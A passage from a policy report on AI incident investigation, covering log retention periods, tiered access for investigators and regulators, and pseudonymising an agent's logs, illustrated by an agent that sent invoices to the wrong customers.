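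Keeping everything for years is also a poor solution, because the wholesaler's full log would contain every customer's purchases and a thief could take them all at once. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer storage for riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions.

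Companies could also keep different parts of the log for different periods. Model versions, tool names and times take up little space and contain little personal data, so a supplier could keep them for several years and delete the text of emails after a few months. *FALC* (2026) notes that providers typically retain usage and billing records, which, even after the text is deleted, might show that an agent called a model at the time of an incident.

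As soon as the wholesaler reports the mix-up, the supplier should suspend deletion of that run's records and ask the model developer to do the same. A shared run number would let both companies find the right entries even if their clocks differ.

### Who may see the log

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access an investigator can have. White-box access covers the model's internals and training data, grey-box access covers the logs, prompts and tool records, and black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. In the invoice case, the model developer would have white-box access, the agent's supplier would have grey-box access, and a regulator would initially have black-box access. With that access, the regulator could show that invoices went to the wrong people but would struggle to prove why.

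Giving every investigator all the evidence would expose customers' data and companies' trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit a reporting duty by causing an incident at a rival company, so that the resulting report would reveal how the rival's system works. They therefore separate the evidence a company must keep from the smaller part it discloses.

Combining their proposal with those of Ezell, Longpre and Bieringer and their colleagues suggests access tiers like these:

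| Reader | What the reader may see |
|---|---|
| The public and incident databases | Product, version, type of harm and confirmed cause |
| Developers with a similar flaw | Steps to reproduce it, and the relevant log entries without personal data |
| Vetted researchers | The same for many incidents, plus the written descriptions |
| Regulators and independent investigators | Complete logs and the system prompt, with supervised tests of the exact model version |

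The model's internals can stay on the developer's computers, where investigators can run their tests. A report can identify the model by its exact version without including any of its code. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could act as an intermediary when a company doesn't trust the recipient.

Pustozerova and colleagues would go further and leave narrative text out of standardised reports, because categories reveal less about people. That would protect privacy but remove the kind of description that helped FinCEN's analysts notice deepfake fraud before it had a label. Letting only vetted readers see the narrative seems better than dropping it.

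Removing personal data from a log can also remove evidence of the cause. If the supplier blacks out every email address, the log no longer shows that the lookup returned Anna's address and the agent used Ben's. The supplier should instead replace each address with a random code and use the same code wherever that address appears. An outside engineer could then see that the lookup returned "customer 17" and the agent wrote to "customer 18", without learning who either customer is.
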